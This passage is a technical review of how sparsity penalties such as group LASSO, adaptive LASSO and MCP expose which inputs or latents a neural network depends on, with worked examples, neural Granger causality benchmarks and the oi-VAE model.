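# Sparsity penalties on latent representations as a way to show which dependencies a model uses

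## Background on dependencies, sparsity penalties and sensitivity

A sparsity penalty is a term added to a model's training objective to make many of the model's values exactly zero. The technique comes from linear regression, where it selects a few useful predictors from a long list. In neural networks, people have mostly used it to make models smaller, but it can also help find out what a model relies on. If training removes most of the connections between variables and the model still predicts well, the remaining connections look like a map of its dependencies. A dependency, or edge, runs from one variable to another when changing the first can change the second. Neural Granger causality applies this idea to the inputs of forecasting networks, and sparse autoencoders apply a related idea to the internals of language models.

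A network computes a vector of hidden variables between its input and its output. This vector is called the latent representation, and each of its components is a latent. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of the variables in the layer below, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a dense layer, every unit has a weight for every variable in the layer below. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce prediction error. This alone almost never makes a weight exactly zero, so every output ends up connected to every input.

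The sizes of the weights are not much help either, because individual weights don't show how much an output relies on an input. An input influences an output along paths through the hidden units, and the strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. The network drawn in *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (Allerbo and Jörnsten, 2021) has only three hidden layers of three units, but there are 27 paths between any one input and any one output. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) puts the number of paths at around 10⁵³ for ResNet18, an image network that is small by current standards. A large weight may have little effect because the next layer multiplies the output of the unit it feeds by almost zero, and two strong paths may cancel each other out.

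### L1, group LASSO and L0

Training with a sparsity penalty minimises the prediction error plus λ times the penalty, where λ is a strength the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer edges, so any sparse map depends on the chosen λ.

The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, |θ₁| + |θ₂| + … . Regression with this penalty is called the LASSO. Group LASSO divides the parameters into groups and penalizes the sum of the groups' lengths, where the length ‖θ‖ of a group is the square root of the sum of its squared parameters. Many versions multiply each length by the square root of the group's size to treat small and large groups comparably. A length is zero only when every parameter in the group is zero, so the model drops or keeps each group as a whole. Ghosh and Mukherjee (2025) explain in *Learning under Latent Group Sparsity via Diffusion on Networks* that this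 is useful because plain L1 treats all variables alike and can drop some members of a natural group while keeping the others.

The L0 penalty counts the non-zero entries, whatever their size, so it is the natural penalty for someone who wants a short list of edges. But the count stays the same when a weight moves from 3 to 2.9 and changes only at zero, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues, 2016) describes L1 as the usual convex substitute. The main alternative attaches a random on/off gate to each weight or unit and penalises the probability that the gate is open, which is differentiable.

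The meaning of a zero depends on how the weights are grouped. Scardapane and colleagues put all the outgoing weights of a unit into one group. If the unit is an input, a zero group means that the network ignores that input entirely; if it is a hidden unit, it can be deleted. They illustrate the difference with a small matrix connecting two lower units to five upper ones. L1 removes four of the ten connections in a scattered pattern, which leaves both lower units connected. Group LASSO removes all five outgoing connections of one lower unit, which eliminates that unit. Combining the two penalties removes seven connections. The L1 result is nearly useless for reading dependencies, even though 40% of the weights are zero.

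### Why the zeros are exact

A training method suited to these penalties alternates two moves. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the prediction error, and then a shrinkage step (the technical name is a proximal step) that pulls each group towards zero. Write w for the group's current value and t for the learning rate times λ. The shrinkage step replaces w with the vector v that minimises

t‖v‖ + ½‖v − w‖²

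The first term rewards a short vector and the second rewards staying near w. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, solves it as follows. The penalty depends only on length, so the best v must point the same way as w, and v = γw for some γ that is zero or positive. Substituting gives tγ‖w‖ + ½(γ − 1)²‖w‖². The derivative with respect to γ is t‖w‖ + (γ − 1)‖w‖², and it vanishes at γ = 1 − t/‖w‖. When ‖w‖ is smaller than t this value is negative, which the set-up does not allow, and the minimum sits at the boundary γ = 0. Both cases together make up the rule

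w → max(0, 1 − t/‖w‖)·w

When t = 2, the group (3, 4), which has length 5, is multiplied by 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 and becomes (1.8, 2.4). The group (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so its factor would be negative (1 − 2/1 = −1), and the group is set to (0, 0) instead. Each group's length falls by t, or to zero if it was less than t.

A penalty on the squared length, known as weight decay in neural networks, instead pulls less strongly as the weight gets smaller. The table compares the rules at t = 2. Each is derived from the same kind of minimisation, with (t/2)‖v‖² as the squared penalty.

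| Starting group | Squared length | L1 | Group LASSO | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1, 1.33) | (1, 2) | (1.8, 2.4) | (3, 4) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.27) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 6) | (0.33, 2) | (0, 4) | (0.67, 4.03) | (0, 6) |

The squared penalty never turns a non-zero number into zero. In the group (1, 6), L1 sets the 1 to zero and keeps the 6, while group LASSO keeps both because the group's norm is large enough. L0 does not change the values it keeps, whereas L1 and group LASSO shrink them.

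That last effect is called shrinkage, and it matters to anyone who wants to know how strong a dependency is as well as whether it exists. In the example, (3, 4) was not close to being removed but still lost 40% of its length. Allerbo and Jörnsten address shrinkage in two ways. They first train without the penalty, then penalise each connection in inverse proportion to the square of its unpenalised strength, so that strong connections are penalised little (the "adaptive" LASSO). Afterwards they train again with no penalty, holding the zeros at zero. Another reason to use the adaptive version is a 2006 result by Zou, cited in *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020), that the standard LASSO is not consistent under certain conditions, meaning that more data need not lead it to the right answer. The same paper suggests calling a network's surviving parameters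 "relevant" or "important" rather than "true", which seems right, since many different weight settings compute the same function.

Plain gradient descent does not produce exact zeros, even with an L1 penalty. Suppose a weight is 0.004 and the penalty moves it by 0.01 at every step. The weight goes to −0.006, then back to 0.004, and keeps alternating. A shrinkage step would have stopped at zero. Scardapane and colleagues use standard optimisers and delete everything below a small threshold when training ends. This practice is common and often harmless, but the choice of threshold determines which of the weakest edges remain.

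### What counts as an edge

The basic measure of sensitivity is the Jacobian, the table whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ of output i with respect to input j. One can compute it between any two sets of variables in a network, latents included. In a linear model the Jacobian is the same everywhere and equals the weights. In a nonlinear one it changes from input to input, so researchers usually average its absolute values over a dataset. (Absolute values, because the derivative of x² is negative on one side of zero and positive on the other, and a plain average over symmetric data would come to nothing.)

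People use the word "edge" for a non-zero path of weights, for a non-zero sensitivity on the data, and for a causal link in the world. These are easy to confuse, but in simple cases one can exist without another.

A missing path does guarantee a missing sensitivity. Allerbo and Jörnsten prove that in a feedforward network with bounded weights and activations, if every path from an input to an output contains a zero weight, then the derivative is zero at every possible input. The reverse fails. Take one input x, two hidden units and one output:

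h₁ = ReLU(2x), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − 2h₂

At x = 3 the hidden units are 6 and 3, and y = 6 − 6 = 0. The output is zero for every other x too, so the Jacobian is zero. Yet all four weights are non-zero, and the two paths have products 2 and −2. Allerbo and Jörnsten measure a connection by the square root of the summed squares of its path products, which is about 2.83 here because squaring removes the signs that make the paths cancel. A graph of non-zero weights can therefore contain edges that the function lacks, though it cannot omit edges that the function has. A penalty raises the training loss when a network contains a useless cancelling pair, and the best penalised solution would not contain this one. But training rarely reaches the best solution, and hidden units that cancel for one input may also transmit another, so it is worth checking for near-cancellation.

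Besides cancellation, an inactive ReLU can also produce a path without a sensitivity. Suppose y = ReLU(x − 5) and every value of x in the data lies between 0 and 4. The derivative is zero at every data point, so the average Jacobian shows no dependency, yet x = 6 gives an output of 1. Whether the model "uses" x here depends on whether anyone will ever supply a value above 5, and a derivative cannot settle that because it describes only infinitesimal changes. Ablation, which means overwriting a variable and observing what changes, can find such dependencies if the overwriting value is large enough, but it tests the model on inputs it may never have received.

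The dependencies a model uses can also differ from causal links in the world. A network that predicts storms from a barometer has a large derivative with respect to the reading, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Conversely, if a real cause hardly varied in the training data, the trained model may not depend on it at all. Measurements on the model alone therefore can't show what causes what in the world.

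"Sparse" is similarly ambiguous. Allerbo and Jörnsten explain this with the linear case Z = XW, where each row of X is an observation, each row of Z holds that observation's latents, and W holds the weights. If W is sparse, each latent depends on few inputs. If Z is sparse, each observation activates few latents, but each of those may still depend on every input. The sparse autoencoders in the literature have this second kind of sparsity, called activation sparsity. In a deeper network, the first kind also splits into weight sparsity, where most parameters are zero, and dependency sparsity, where each output depends on few inputs or latents. Scattered zeros can make the weights sparse, but they remove the dependency between two variables only if they break every path between them.

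### The rescaling loophole

A single unit with incoming weight vector w and outgoing weight a has output a·ReLU(w·x). Dividing w by 10 and multiplying a by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, but it reduces any L1 or group LASSO penalty on w to a tenth of its value. For example, with w = (3, 4), a = 2 and x = (1, 1), the output is 2 × 7 = 14. After the rescaling, the output is 20 × 0.7 = 14, but the length of w has dropped from 5 to 0.5. Repeating this rescaling during training can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without removing any edge.

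Rescaling can also cause the shrinkage step to remove a unit it would otherwise keep. With t = 2, the step leaves the original (3, 4) nonzero but sets the rescaled (0.3, 0.4) to zero, although both versions of the unit compute the same function. Rescaling can distort comparisons between inputs as well. Suppose x₁ feeds only unit A, x₂ feeds only unit B, and all weights equal 1. If unit A alone is rescaled in the same way, the first-layer weight of x₁ becomes a tenth of that of x₂, though each input's influence on the output is unchanged. Lebeurrier and colleagues give the version with a bias, written here in slightly altered notation as u·ReLU(vx + b). In this version, multiplying v and b by any positive number and dividing u by it changes neither the function nor the products uv and ub along the paths.

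One remedy is to fix the scale. In *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers*, Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026) hold each hidden unit's incoming weights (with the bias) at length one and put the group LASSO penalty on its outgoing weights. With ReLU, this doesn't reduce what the network can express, because any scale removed from the incoming weights can move to the outgoing ones. The other usual remedy is to penalise both layers, so that shrinking one side by rescaling increases the penalty on the other. With the penalty ½(‖w‖² + a²), the unit above has a penalty of ½(25 + 4) = 14.5. Rescaling can reduce this to a minimum of 10, which equals ‖w‖·|a|, by making ‖w‖ and |a| both √10.

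Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, prove that this balance holds for every ReLU unit in a network trained to the optimum with weight decay. They conclude that weight decay on both layers together has the same minimum as group LASSO on the outgoing weights with the incoming weights held at length one, even though weight decay on a single layer gives no zeros, as the table above showed. Kulick and colleagues extend the equivalence to a wider family of penalties and activation functions. The equivalence matters little in practice, however, if training never reaches the optimum. *PathProx* (2022) reports that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions that theory allows. Kulick and colleagues add that the smooth two-layer penalty reaches exact zeros only in the limit, while the shrinkage step removes units in finitely many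 steps. Their own implementation also follows their theorem only loosely. It normalises once before working on each pair of layers, because they found that repeating the normalisation inside the loop could do harm, so the scale can drift again in between.

Both remedies determine which hidden units to keep, which is slightly different from determining which inputs an output depends on. To find those inputs, one can penalise the path products. *Path-SGD* (2015) defines such a penalty and shows that rescaling does not affect it. Allerbo and Jörnsten group the paths by their two endpoints, so a group at zero means the two variables are disconnected.

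### Spurious edges and unfaithful edges

Suppose a heater responds to thermometer A. Thermometer B hangs next to A and shows almost the same temperature all year. Somebody trains a network to predict the heater's power from the readings, and the network learns to rely on B alone.

The edge from B to the heater is spurious because the model uses it but the process that produced the data does not contain it. Suppose somebody explains the model with a diagram in which the arrow runs from A to the heater. That arrow is correct about the heater but unfaithful to the model, which does not use A. Anyone who checked the diagram against the real wiring would judge it correct, and would be wrong about what the model does when B breaks.

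The two failures therefore need different tests. Finding spurious edges requires knowing the true process, which usually means using simulated data. A common score is the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges by which the recovered graph differs from the true one. To find unfaithful edges, one computes the model's Jacobian or ablates a variable and compares the result with the explanation. Because the network is sensitive to B, the Jacobian can show that the edge from B exists and how strong it is, but recognizing the edge as spurious requires knowledge of the heater.

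Sparsity penalties do not prevent spurious edges of this kind and may even make them look more convincing. If A and B are identical on the data, a linear predictor's fit depends only on the sum of their two coefficients. If the best sum is 1, then (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) fit equally well, and each has an L1 penalty of 1. The squared penalty is smallest for the even split. With L1, the outcome depends on the starting point or on tiny amounts of noise, and the result can be a single clean edge even though A and B are indistinguishable in the data.

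### Penalising a model and describing a model

Researchers can apply the same penalty to a model during training, which changes the model. They can also use it after training to fit a sparse description of the model. This leaves the model unchanged, but the description may be wrong.

The arithmetic in this small example is the same in both cases. We fit a linear formula to the rule y = x₁ + 0.1x₂, where the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, by minimising half the mean squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength 0.2. The penalty shrinks each coefficient by 0.2, or to zero if it is smaller than that, so the fitted formula is y = 0.8x₁.

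If the rule is a process in the world and the formula is the trained model, then the model does not use x₂. Its derivative with respect to x₂ is zero everywhere, so a map with the single edge from x₁ is faithful. But training without the penalty would have produced a different model with somewhat better predictions, and findings about the penalized model need not apply to it.

Suppose instead that the rule is the finished model and the formula is a description of it. The model still uses x₁ with a strength of 1 and x₂ with a strength of 0.1, whatever the formula contains. The description has lost the edge for x₂ and understated the one for x₁. When variables are correlated, it can also include an edge that the model lacks, as in the diagram that pointed to thermometer A. A good fit on the data does not rule this out, because A and B are interchangeable there. Sparse autoencoders also describe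 a finished model, so what they show about a language model needs to be checked against the language model itself.

Kulick and colleagues take an intermediate approach, starting with trained networks, including the language model OPT-1.3B, and applying the penalty while continuing to update the weights. The resulting zeros are real in the smaller network, but they are only indirect evidence about the original one, because the remaining weights may have changed to compensate for the deleted ones.

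## Group LASSO on the inputs of forecasting networks

Forecasting is a good place to test input penalties because a simulator can supply both the data and the true dependencies. The best-known method is neural Granger causality, which trains networks to predict several time series from their joint past, with a group LASSO penalty on the input weights. The inputs that keep nonzero weights become the edges of a graph. *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery* (Tank, Covert and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on two simulated systems. *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) added recurrent networks and a gene-expression benchmark.

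Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a relation of prediction. Series j Granger-causes series i if the past of j improves the forecast of i beyond what the past of i and of the other series already gives. The classical test uses a linear model, the vector autoregression or VAR:

x(t) = A₁x(t−1) + … + A_K x(t−K) + e(t)

Here x(t) holds all p series at time t, K is the longest lag, and e(t) is noise. The entry of A_k in row i and column j is the effect of series j on series i after k steps. Series j does not Granger-cause series i exactly when that entry is zero at every lag. In the nonlinear version, a function gᵢ of the past values of all the series replaces row i of the matrices. Series j then does not Granger-cause series i when changing j's past values never changes the value of gᵢ.

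### One network for each output

A forecaster normally has one network with p outputs. Suppose series 1 feeds a hidden unit that in turn feeds outputs 2 and 3, but the true process has an edge only from 1 to 2. Setting the outgoing weights of series 1 to zero would delete both edges. Deleting only the edge from 1 to 3 requires a pattern of zeros deeper in the network, and it is hard to write a penalty that produces one. A joint network also forces every output to use the same lags. Tank and colleagues therefore train a separate network for each output series. The drawback is that this requires p networks, which share no latents.

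In the network for output i, the group for input j consists of all weights from series j into the first hidden layer, at every lag. With ten hidden units and five lags, the group has 50 weights.

The optimiser applies the shrinkage step from the background section to these groups, which produces exact zeros. A line search sets the step size. The datasets are small enough to compute each gradient on all of the data.

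Plain group LASSO treats all lags alike, so a researcher who sets K too high gives every input more weights with which to fit noise. The hierarchical version uses nested groups. For three lags whose weight blocks have lengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the penalty on one input is

√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) + √(a₂² + a₃²) + a₃

A block of length 1 adds 1 to the penalty at lag 1 and 3 at lag 3. Once lag 3 is in use, small weights at lags 1 and 2 add almost nothing to the penalty, so the solution keeps every lag up to some point and none beyond it. The shrinkage step runs through the groups from smallest to largest. With a threshold of 1 and block lengths of 3, 1.5 and 0.8 at lags 1, 2 and 3, the last block is shorter than the threshold and goes to zero. The group of lags 2 and 3 then has length 1.5 and shrinks to 0.5. The full group has length 3.04 and also shrinks by 1, which leaves about 2.01 at lag 1 and 0.34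 at lag 2. The longest lag kept for this input is therefore two.

The recurrent version uses an LSTM, a network that reads the series one time step at a time and updates a hidden state through gates. Four matrices carry the current input into the gates and the memory, and the group for series j is column j of all four stacked together. The network uses the same matrices at every time step, so this column applies to series j at every lag. This removes the need to set a maximum lag, but it also means the penalty cannot show which lags matter. In *Granger Causality Using Neural Networks*, Horváth, Sultan and Ombao (2022) select lags by multiplying each input by one factor for its series and another for its lag, and penalising the factors. On linear test data with enough observations, their LSTM recovered lags 1 to 3 in one run and 3 to 5 in another.

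Tank and colleagues say that zero outgoing weights are sufficient but not necessary for an input to have no influence, because nonzero weights can cancel. They expect the penalty to discourage cancellation and take their good simulation scores as support. This support is indirect because the scores compare the graph with the simulator, so an input whose weights cancel would count as a false edge even though the network does not depend on it. Computing each trained network's derivatives with respect to its remaining inputs would check for cancellation more directly.

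### Tests with a known graph

The main simulated test is Lorenz-96, a simplified climate model in which the variables sit on a ring:

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂)xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F

Each variable depends on itself and three neighbours. With 20 variables, 80 of the 400 possible edges are real. A larger forcing constant F makes the system more chaotic.

Tank and colleagues score the networks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. They sweep λ over a range and plot the share of true edges that remain against the share of false edges that remain. A score of 50 is chance, and 100 means that some range of λ separates true edges from false ones perfectly. Over five simulated datasets with F = 10, the ordinary feedforward networks (MLPs) scored 95.7 with 500 time points and 99.1 with 1,000, while the LSTMs scored 76.1 and 90.0. With F = 40, the LSTMs scored higher, with 87.5 and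 96.25 against 86.5 and 92.0 for the MLPs.

The hierarchical penalty was less sensitive to the maximum lag than the plain group LASSO, as intended. With F = 20 and 750 time points, raising the maximum lag from 5 to 20 lowered the plain group LASSO's score from 89.2 to 84.2, while the hierarchical penalty's score stayed at about 94. A smaller experiment shows how much a single graph depends on λ. On data from a linear process with true lag 3, λ = 0.01 gave some false edges and some lags that were too long, while λ = 0.037 gave the right graph with almost perfect lags.

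The harder test is DREAM3, a public challenge with simulated gene-expression data. It has five networks of 100 genes each, two modelled on *E. coli* and three on yeast. Each network has only 966 time points, split into 46 short runs of 21. Tank and colleagues compared their MLPs and LSTMs with published results for a linear VAR with a LASSO penalty, a dynamic Bayesian network (G1DBN), and a kernel regression method (OKVAR). The LSTMs had the best AUROC on all five networks. The MLPs beat the older methods on two, tied with G1DBN on a third, and fell slightly behind OKVAR on the two *E. coli* networks. Both did much better than the older methods on AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on what share of the reported edges are true. AUPR is more useful here because, when true edges are rare, a method can reach a high AUROC even if most of the edges it reports are false.

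Horváth and colleagues ran the same kinds of model again and got a different ranking. Their AUPR scores, averaged over three random initialisations, were:

| Model | *E. coli* 1 | *E. coli* 2 | Yeast 1 | Yeast 2 | Yeast 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear VAR | 29.2 | 29.8 | 27.6 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 25.2 | 23.1 | 45.6 | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 38.5 | 37.9 | 39.4 | 24.1 | 21.8 |
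| LSTM, one layer | 23.7 | 23.4 | 32.1 | 19.5 | 20.2 |
| LSTM, two layers | 30.8 | 35.6 | 31.6 | 23.0 | 21.2 |

The LSTMs are no longer best on any network, and the linear model beats the one-layer LSTM on three of the five. The two studies trained their models differently. Horváth and colleagues put the penalty into the loss and used Adam, a standard optimiser that doesn't produce exact zeros, so they choose a threshold by looking at the coefficients. They also say that more tuning would probably help the LSTMs. Still, a ranking that changes with the training procedure is weak evidence that one architecture finds gene networks better than another.

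In the experiments by Horváth and colleagues, the linear VAR had the worst prediction error on held-out data on almost every task, yet it was among the best at recovering the graph. They explain that a model can find the right inputs without predicting well. The model keeps an input if using it lowers the error by even slightly more than it raises the penalty, and a crude linear approximation is often enough for that. So a correct graph is not evidence that the model has learned how the inputs combine.

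### What the theory guarantees

A high AUROC means that true edges tend to remain at larger values of λ than false ones. But producing a single graph requires choosing one λ, and the set of edges at that λ can be badly wrong even when the ordering is good. Statisticians call a method selection-consistent if the probability that it keeps exactly the right inputs approaches one as the amount of data grows.

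Two papers prove this for the adaptive version of group LASSO. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) covers networks with one hidden layer and the tanh activation. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) extends the result to deep networks and no longer requires the trained network to be the same size as the one that generated the data.

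The procedure has the same two stages as the adaptive LASSO in the background section, except that the first fit uses ordinary group LASSO. The second fit divides the penalty on each input by the length of that input's weight group in the first fit, raised to a power γ. With γ = 2, an input whose group had length 2 gets a penalty factor of 0.25, and one whose group had length 0.1 gets a factor of 100.

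The proof follows the same two stages. Dinh and Ho show that as the data grow, the first fit keeps the group lengths of true inputs above a fixed positive number, while those of irrelevant inputs shrink towards zero at a known rate. The penalty factors therefore stay bounded for true inputs and go to infinity for irrelevant ones. If the second fit kept an irrelevant input with a weight group of length r, deleting that input would raise the prediction error by at most a constant times r, and would lower the penalty by r times a factor that grows without limit. With enough data, the drop in the penalty exceeds the rise in error, so the best second fit leaves out the irrelevant inputs.

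The theorem needs several assumptions, and forecasting breaks at least one of them:

- The samples are independent. Successive windows of a time series overlap and are not.
- Some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true function exactly, and the network stays the same size as the data grow.
- The activation function is analytic, which admits tanh and the sigmoid and excludes ReLU because of its kink.
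- The inputs have a positive density over their whole domain, so no input is an exact function of the others. Two identical thermometers would violate this. So would a noise-free Lorenz-96 simulation, where the 20 values at one moment determine all later ones.
- The fit is the true minimum of the penalised loss, which gradient training does not promise.

So the result does not cover neural Granger causality as people use it, but it shows that using a deep network does not in itself rule out correct selection.

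Simulations in the same paper show that plain group LASSO can be far from consistent in practice. Dinh and Ho generated 100 datasets of 5,000 samples from a network with three hidden layers, in which 10 of 50 inputs mattered, and chose λ by prediction error on held-out data. The adaptive version found exactly the right inputs in 63 runs, while plain group LASSO did so in none. In all but one run, plain group LASSO kept every true input but failed to drop the irrelevant ones. When the adaptive version made mistakes, it mostly removed inputs that mattered. Dinh and Ho leave open whether group LASSO is inconsistent for neural networks.

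### Over-shrinkage and concave penalties

Group LASSO keeps many useless inputs, which Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, attribute to shrinkage. A λ large enough to remove the noise inputs also shortens the weight groups of the true inputs by the same amount. This makes the predictions worse, and the fit compensates by admitting unimportant variables. Because λ controls both which inputs stay and how strong they can be, the usual practice of choosing the λ with the lowest validation error leads to a smaller value, which shrinks the true inputs less but lets the noise inputs back in.

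Luo and Halabi object that the adaptive penalty's guarantee covers only continuous outcomes and assumes that the true function is itself a neural network. They propose two concave penalties, which don't require an initial fit. The simpler one is the minimax concave penalty (MCP). As the norm of a group's weights grows from zero, MCP at first rises as steeply as the group LASSO penalty, then flattens, and stops rising once the norm exceeds aλ, where a is a constant the researcher sets. MCP therefore doesn't shrink groups above that threshold towards zero.

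With a threshold of 2 and a = 2, the shrinkage step becomes:

- a group shorter than 2 goes to zero;
- a group with length between 2 and 4 loses 2, and the step then doubles what is left;
- a group longer than 4 stays as it is.

Under this penalty, the group (3, 4) from the background section keeps its full length of 5, whereas group LASSO shortened it by 40%. A group of length 3 shrinks to 2, compared with 1 under group LASSO. The other penalty, SCAD, uses a slightly different middle range. Luo and Halabi also put a small squared penalty on all the network's weights, which closes the rescaling loophole.

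Concave penalties make the optimisation harder because they add local minima to a problem that already has many. Luo and Halabi therefore start at a small λ, with nearly all inputs in the network, and raise λ step by step, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Lowering λ from a large value failed in their tests, as the network stayed sparse until λ became very small and then abruptly started using all the inputs.

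They tested the method on a function of four inputs,

f(x) = log(|x₁| + 0.1) + x₁x₂ + x₂ + exp(x₃ + x₄)

with either 16 or 996 irrelevant inputs alongside, 500 samples and 200 repetitions. With 20 inputs in total, group LASSO kept 19.3 on average, including 96% of the irrelevant ones. MCP kept 4.2. With 1,000 inputs, group LASSO kept 245 and still missed 29% of the true ones, whereas MCP kept 4.1 and missed 6%. More data did not help group LASSO on the smaller problem, where its false-positive rate had been 87% with 300 samples. MCP does have a cost: with 20 inputs and 500 samples it missed 4.2% of the true inputs, against 0.6% for group LASSO, although a method that keeps nearly everything will naturally miss little.

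These large differences come from tests on one smooth function with independent inputs, the easiest case for telling inputs apart. Lagged inputs from a real time series are strongly correlated, so the gain may not carry over. Repeating the comparison on Lorenz-96 or DREAM3 would help test this. The journal version, Luo and Halabi (2025), which has the same title, adds finite-sample guarantees for selection and prediction.

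### The xLSTM version

*Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs* (Poonia, Divo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the design with one network per output but makes the forecaster an xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM with exponential gates. It also lets the penalty strength differ between inputs and change during training.

Each input w has a coefficient α_w, and the coefficients for one output are positive and add up to one. The shrinkage step shortens the input's weight group by an amount proportional to λα_w. Between shrinkage steps, gradient descent lowers α_w if the group is longer than the α-weighted average and raises it if the group is shorter. Suppose two inputs have group lengths 3 and 1 and start with α = 0.5 each. The average is 2, so the first coefficient falls and the second rises, and the next shrinkage step shortens the second group more than the first. The method resembles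 the adaptive LASSO, except that the penalty factors come from the current fit instead of a completed earlier one. Because strong inputs get lighter penalties and so stay strong, an early mistake can reinforce itself. Poonia and colleagues keep the coefficients fixed for the first 1,500 steps so that the weights are informative by the time the coefficients start to change.

They justify the exact zeros by saying that earlier models only shrink weights to near zero and so need a threshold. That is true of models trained by gradient descent alone, like those of Horváth and colleagues, but Tank and colleagues' optimiser already produced exact zeros in 2018.

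The AUROC scores on Lorenz-96 with 20 variables are mixed. GC-KAN is a competing method built on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions.

| Model | F = 10, 250 points | F = 10, 500 | F = 10, 1,000 | F = 40, 250 points | F = 40, 500 | F = 40, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 86.6 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 89.6 | 95.5 |
| LSTM | 81.3 | 93.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
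| GC-KAN | 86.9 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 95.7 |
| xLSTM | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 71.1 | 88.0 | 91.4 |

In the milder system the xLSTM is clearly best, and its lead of more than 12 points with 250 time points is impressive. In the chaotic system it comes last with both 250 and 1,000 time points. Poonia and colleagues suggest that with little data the coefficients start to move before the weights are well trained, which fits the result with 250 time points but not the one with 1,000. They copied the baseline scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the models. Such scores vary a good deal between versions. The LSTM's score at F = 10 with 500 time points is 93.4 in this table but was 76.1 in the 2018 paper by Tank and colleagues. Differences of one or two points in the table probably mean little.

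### Edges from an unobserved common cause

All of these methods estimate which observed series help to predict which others. Granger's definition, as Horváth and colleagues state it, requires comparing the forecast from all the information in the universe with the forecast from all of it except series X. *An Introduction to Stochastic Deep Learning* notes that in practice people condition only on the other observed series.

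A small example shows what goes wrong. Let z be random noise with variance 1 that drives two series, x after one step and y after two:

x(t) = z(t−1) + noise, y(t) = z(t−2) + noise

where the added noises are independent and also have variance 1. Nothing runs from x to y. If z is in the dataset, the past of x adds nothing to the forecast of y. If z is missing, then x(t−1) is the best available evidence about z(t−2), and the best forecast of y(t) is 0.5·x(t−1). A network trained on x and y will learn roughly this function. The edge from x to y is then spurious and perfectly faithful: the model uses x, its derivative with respect to x is about 0.5, and ablating x makes the forecast worse. More data only brings the estimate closer to 0.5. A larger λ is no remedy either, since it would delete a real edge of strength 0.3 on a comparable input before it deleted this one.

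The DREAM3 simulator includes hidden factors that are missing from the data, and these may cause some of the false edges. The scores do not distinguish such edges from ordinary estimation errors.

With real data, there is no score for how accurate the graph is. Tank and colleagues also trained their LSTMs on motion-capture recordings of two people doing exercises such as squats, jumping jacks and running in place. At the largest λ they show, the graph still has edges in both directions between the right and left knees, which they interpret as each knee leading the other in turn. These edges make sense as a description of how to forecast each knee's movement. But a person's nervous system moves both legs, and it is not among the 54 recorded series, so we can't tell from the graph whether the left knee would move differently if someone held the right one still.

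## Group LASSO between latents and the variables they explain

Neural Granger causality uses a group LASSO penalty to find edges between measured series. The same penalty can be applied to the weights between a model's latents and the variables it reconstructs from them, so that the pattern of zeroed weights shows which latents influence which variables. These edges are harder to interpret because latents have no meaning until the model is trained.

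### A separate generator for each group of outputs

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each observation x into a few latents z and reconstructs x from them. An encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent. Training samples z from the normal distribution with those means and variances, and a generator predicts x from z. The objective combines the reconstruction error with a term that keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution, in which the latents are independent and have variance 1. The generator in an ordinary VAE uses every latent to predict every variable in x.

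Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis*, introduced a version called the output-interpretable VAE, or oi-VAE. The researcher first divides the outputs into groups, such as the angles of one joint. Each group g then gets its own generator f_g, with a matrix W_g in front of it:

prediction for group g = f_g(W_g z)

The latent-to-group matrix W_g has one column per latent. Suppose there are three latents and W_g has the rows (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The generator f_g then receives 2z₁ + z₃ and z₁ − z₃. The second column is zero, so neither input includes z₂, and the derivative of the group's outputs with respect to z₂ is zero everywhere, whatever function f_g is.

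### How the prior becomes a penalty

A VAE is a probability model, so Ainsworth and colleagues derive their penalty from a prior distribution over the weights. Each column w with p entries has a variance s, which follows a gamma distribution with shape (p + 1)/2 and rate λ²/2. Given s, every entry of w follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s. Because the entries share this variance, a small s makes the whole column small.

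Integrating over s gives the distribution of w alone. Up to constants, the normal density contributes s^(−p/2)·exp(−‖w‖²/2s) and the gamma density contributes s^((p−1)/2)·exp(−λ²s/2). The powers of s combine to s^(−1/2), and the integral has a closed form:

∫ s^(−1/2) exp(−‖w‖²/2s − λ²s/2) ds = (√(2π)/λ)·exp(−λ‖w‖)

Training maximises the logarithm of the probability, which here is −λ‖w‖ plus a constant. This is the group LASSO penalty on the column.

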